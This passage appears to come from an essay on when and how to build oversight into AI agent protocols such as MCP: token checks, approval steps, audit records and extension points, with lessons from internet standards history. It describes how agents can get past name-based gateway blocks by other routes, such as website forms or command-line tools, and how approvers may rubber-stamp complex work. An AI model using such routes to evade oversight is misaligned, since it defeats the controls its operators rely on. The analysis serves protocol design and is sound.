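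Bun was an unusually suitable project, however. One team owned it and could decide to switch languages, and its test suite of more than a million checks worked whatever language Bun was written in. Because the aim was to keep Bun's behaviour the same, those checks showed when the work was done. A new approval step deliberately changes behaviour, so somebody first has to decide what the right behaviour is and write tests for it.

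In the model, AI reduces the effort of adopting a safeguard but doesn't change the benefit. This could help an operator a lot if they want to add a login but lack the time. It would do little for a safeguard that helps only people other than the operator, and nothing for an abandoned server, because nobody is there to ask an AI to fix it.

### Why they may be harder to change

Every correct program gives the same result when it checks a given signature, but oversight often involves judgement. Suppose a log shows that a manager accepted a 12,000-euro booking two seconds after an assistant asked for approval. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether the manager really approved it. A test suite can check that the assistant displays the request, but not that anyone thought about it, so developers could comply in name only, as many domain owners did with DMARC.

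Some oversight functions also mostly benefit people other than those who carry them out. For example, if a travel agency keeps detailed records of what its agent did, the employer and the hotel may gain more from them than the agency does, and they could use the records against it in a dispute. A guest who loses a room because someone else's agent cancelled the wrong booking has no say in whether that agent's actions are recorded. The agency's incentives to keep records therefore resemble those of a network operator deciding whether to block forged addresses.

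#### Other routes to the same service

A company can reach a Gmail inbox only by sending its message to Gmail, but an agent may have several ways to change a hotel booking. It could call the hotel's MCP server, open the hotel's website, or use a command-line program.

Hiraoku (2026) explains in *MCPはなぜ復権したのか* why some developers preferred command lines to MCP for a time. Early AI applications often gave the model a description of every available tool, even those it didn't need, and then passed it complete results. This used up the limited amount of text the model could process at once. With a command-line program, an agent could look up instructions when it needed them and cut down a large result before the model processed it.

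Developers have since had more reason to go back to MCP. AI applications can now load only the tool descriptions a task requires, and the July redesign made servers easier to run. Agents have also been moving to the cloud, where they don't have the command-line programs already installed on a developer's computer. Hiraoku cautions that the debate isn't evidence that MCP's overall use ever fell.

These developers left MCP because it was less convenient, not to avoid oversight. A mandatory approval step or a detailed log could make it less convenient again.

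Some controls work whichever route an agent takes. The hotel can demand a valid token whether a request comes through MCP or a command-line program, and an AI application can ask its user for approval before using either. But a gateway that blocks the `change_booking` tool by name won't block the same change when an agent makes it by filling in a form on the hotel's website.

Agents can also use other protocols. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists seven further protocols and projects for agents and quotes an analyst who calls the situation a "land grab". Many of them serve different purposes from MCP and A2A, so they aren't direct substitutes. But one of them, the proposed Agent Transport Protocol, would move agents' traffic away from HTTP, and gateways that rely on HTTP headers would then need new software.

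#### Agents that change faster than the rules

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI evaluator METR, found that models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. At that rate of doubling, horizons grow about threefold in the six months between regular MCP releases and about tenfold in the twelve months that MCP's maintainers must wait before removing a feature.

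METR's time horizon trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The tasks are mostly software work, so agents that book hotels may improve at a different rate.

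An agent's capability matters more for some oversight functions than for others. A token check works the same way for a weak agent and a strong one, though a stronger agent may be better at finding flaws in the software that does the checking. Capability matters more for human approval. A person can easily check a change of date, but if an agent presents the equivalent of several days' skilled work, the person will probably click "accept" without examining most of it.

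Technology Liberation Front (2018) calls the general difficulty the "pacing problem" and attributes it partly to the public, who quickly get used to new tools and expect better ones, and partly to governments, which have become less able to adapt.

### Build oversight in now, or wait?

Collingridge (1980) argued in *The social control of technology* that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development, and that by the time the effects are apparent, the technology is often too embedded to control easily. This became known as Collingridge's dilemma. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that harmful effects become evident only as people turn a technology into products and use it on a large scale.

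This has already happened with MCP on a small scale. In November 2024 its developers could have required any login system, but they had not yet seen how thousands of outside operators would implement one. By May 2026, Zhou and colleagues had documented the operators' mistakes in detail, but the maintainers could no longer change the servers that contained them.

#### The case for acting now

Every month that oversight is delayed adds software that somebody will have to update later. Monthly downloads of MCP's main libraries rose by more than 40% between late July and late November 2026, though downloads are a poor measure of the number of users.

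Internet routing shows how much the number of networks affected by a change can grow. According to APNIC, the internet had fewer than 500 networks when its routing protocol, BGP, first went into use, and by 2019 the number was approaching 100,000. A requirement to prove who holds an address would have involved a few hundred operators at the start.

However, those operators might not have been able to meet that requirement. Later proposals to secure BGP still risked overloading routers, and the first DNSSEC standard, designed in 1997, took another eight years to make practical. APNIC credits BGP's long life partly to a design that let networks adopt new features without all switching at once. A heavy early requirement might have slowed BGP's growth or driven networks to a simpler rival.

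MCP is a more recent example. Its maintainers deprecated dynamic client registration, which attackers could abuse, only 16 months after recommending it. Acting early didn't give them the right design, but they could change it fairly quickly because the protocol was still young. Most servers that use OAuth are also probably better protected than they would be with no login at all.

#### The case for waiting

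People who distrust early rules often cite Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a comprehensive set of standards for computer networks that industry representatives began to plan in the late 1970s. Russell (2013), in *The Internet That Wasn't*, writes that if the plan had succeeded, the internet as we know it would never have appeared. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), governments in almost every country favoured OSI and opposed the internet's protocols, which they regarded as a non-standard American technology. The internet's protocols won anyway, but if those governments had succeeded, they would have committed the world to a design that users largely passed over.

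This history also supports acting early. Chiappa (2013), who witnessed these events, considers Russell's account accurate but thinks it gives too much weight to the standards process. The internet's protocols had a head start in deployment, and a network with more users is more useful to join. If an installed base could keep out a rival backed by most of the world's governments, it could also keep out a safeguard introduced late.

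Crocker (2013), who served on the IETF's steering group, disputes a different part of the account. In 1992 engineers were looking for a successor to the internet's addressing protocol, and Crocker thought CLNP, a candidate that came from OSI, had a reasonable chance. But the Internet Architecture Board selected it before the wider community had finished comparing the candidates, which brought existing resentment of the board to a head. In Crocker's account, the mistake was to cut the evaluation short. MCP's maintainers face a similar risk, because they depend on developers to adopt whatever they decide.

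OSI is also an imperfect comparison because it was a complete alternative to the internet, whereas a rule that every server must check tokens changes one step in an existing protocol. It is therefore stronger evidence against a full official blueprint for overseeing agents than against a few early requirements.

Standards bodies can lose control by waiting, too. In the early 1990s, companies began selling devices that let many computers share one internet address. The IETF chose not to standardise them because they didn't fit its idea of how the internet should work. Manufacturers sold them anyway. APNIC reports that because each one behaved a little differently, application developers have had to write extra software to find out which kind they are dealing with. Approval steps and audit records for agents could create the same extra work if every vendor invents its own.

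The evidence supports requiring some oversight functions sooner than others. Engineers understand how to check a token and how to tie it to one server, so MCP's maintainers could reasonably require both now for servers that act on people's accounts. Nobody has yet settled what an approval should cover or what a useful record of an agent's work contains. A strict rule on either could soon be outdated, as happened with dynamic client registration.

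### Leaving room for later rules

Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to prefer decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. For a protocol, this suggests a middle course in which designers reserve message fields, give programs a way to agree on a version, and require every program to support an extension point, where others can add features later.

Thomson and Pauly warn in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (2021) that writing these provisions into a standard isn't enough. Developers often build only what they need at first, and mistakes in the unused parts stay hidden until someone tries to use those parts.

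| Provision for later change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Designers reserved a sixteenth of all IPv4 addresses without saying what for | Nobody has managed to put them to use |
| A field in TLS could hold several kinds of server name | Engineers only ever defined one kind, and software now handles the field too inconsistently to add another |
| Engineers could add new types of DNS record | Old software handled them badly, so SPF's designers used a general text record instead |
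| Email allows new header fields | Mail servers meet unfamiliar fields all the time, and new ones cause few problems |

Email headers stayed flexible because no mail server can work without processing them. In MCP's July 2026 version, every request must now likewise carry certain details in a part of the message called `_meta`, so developers can't easily ignore that part. It could also carry proof of identity or a reference to a person's approval. Thomson and Pauly recommend a few widely used extension points over many specialised ones, which suggests that MCP shouldn't have a separate mechanism for each oversight function.

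Putting one modest feature into regular use early, such as a task identifier that every company in a chain copies into its records, would be more useful than adding an empty field labelled "approval". Different companies might fill that field with different things, and many servers would never read it. Sending meaningless values, as browsers do to keep TLS flexible, can also help, but Thomson and Pauly note that these values exercise only a small part of an extension mechanism and that nobody has shown how well they work in general.

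Equipment between the two ends of a connection can still block new features. Some internet phone systems route calls through intermediaries that drop any field they don't recognise, so new features don't work until somebody updates the intermediary. Thomson and Pauly suggest encrypting more of each message so fewer parties can interfere. But a company's gateway has to read agents' requests to supervise them, so for agents the better remedy is probably a clear rule about which unknown fields a gateway should pass on.

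Engineers can sometimes repair a neglected mechanism. Some DNS servers mishandled the system's main extension method, so resolvers began to switch it off whenever a server had trouble with it. Because of this fallback, the operators of faulty servers never had to fix them. In 2019 the major operators removed the fallback on an agreed day. They could do so because most servers already supported the extension, but coordinating the change took enormous effort, and a small number of sites became unreachable for most users.

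New features are easiest to introduce when nothing breaks without them. Multipath TCP, for example, lets a device use Wi-Fi and a mobile network together, and if equipment on the route blocks it, the connection continues as ordinary TCP. An oversight function can't work like that, because if the hotel's server asks for proof of approval, receives none and changes the booking anyway, the traveller has no more protection than before. Reserved fields and extension points make it possible to send the proof, but someone still has to refuse requests that arrive without it.
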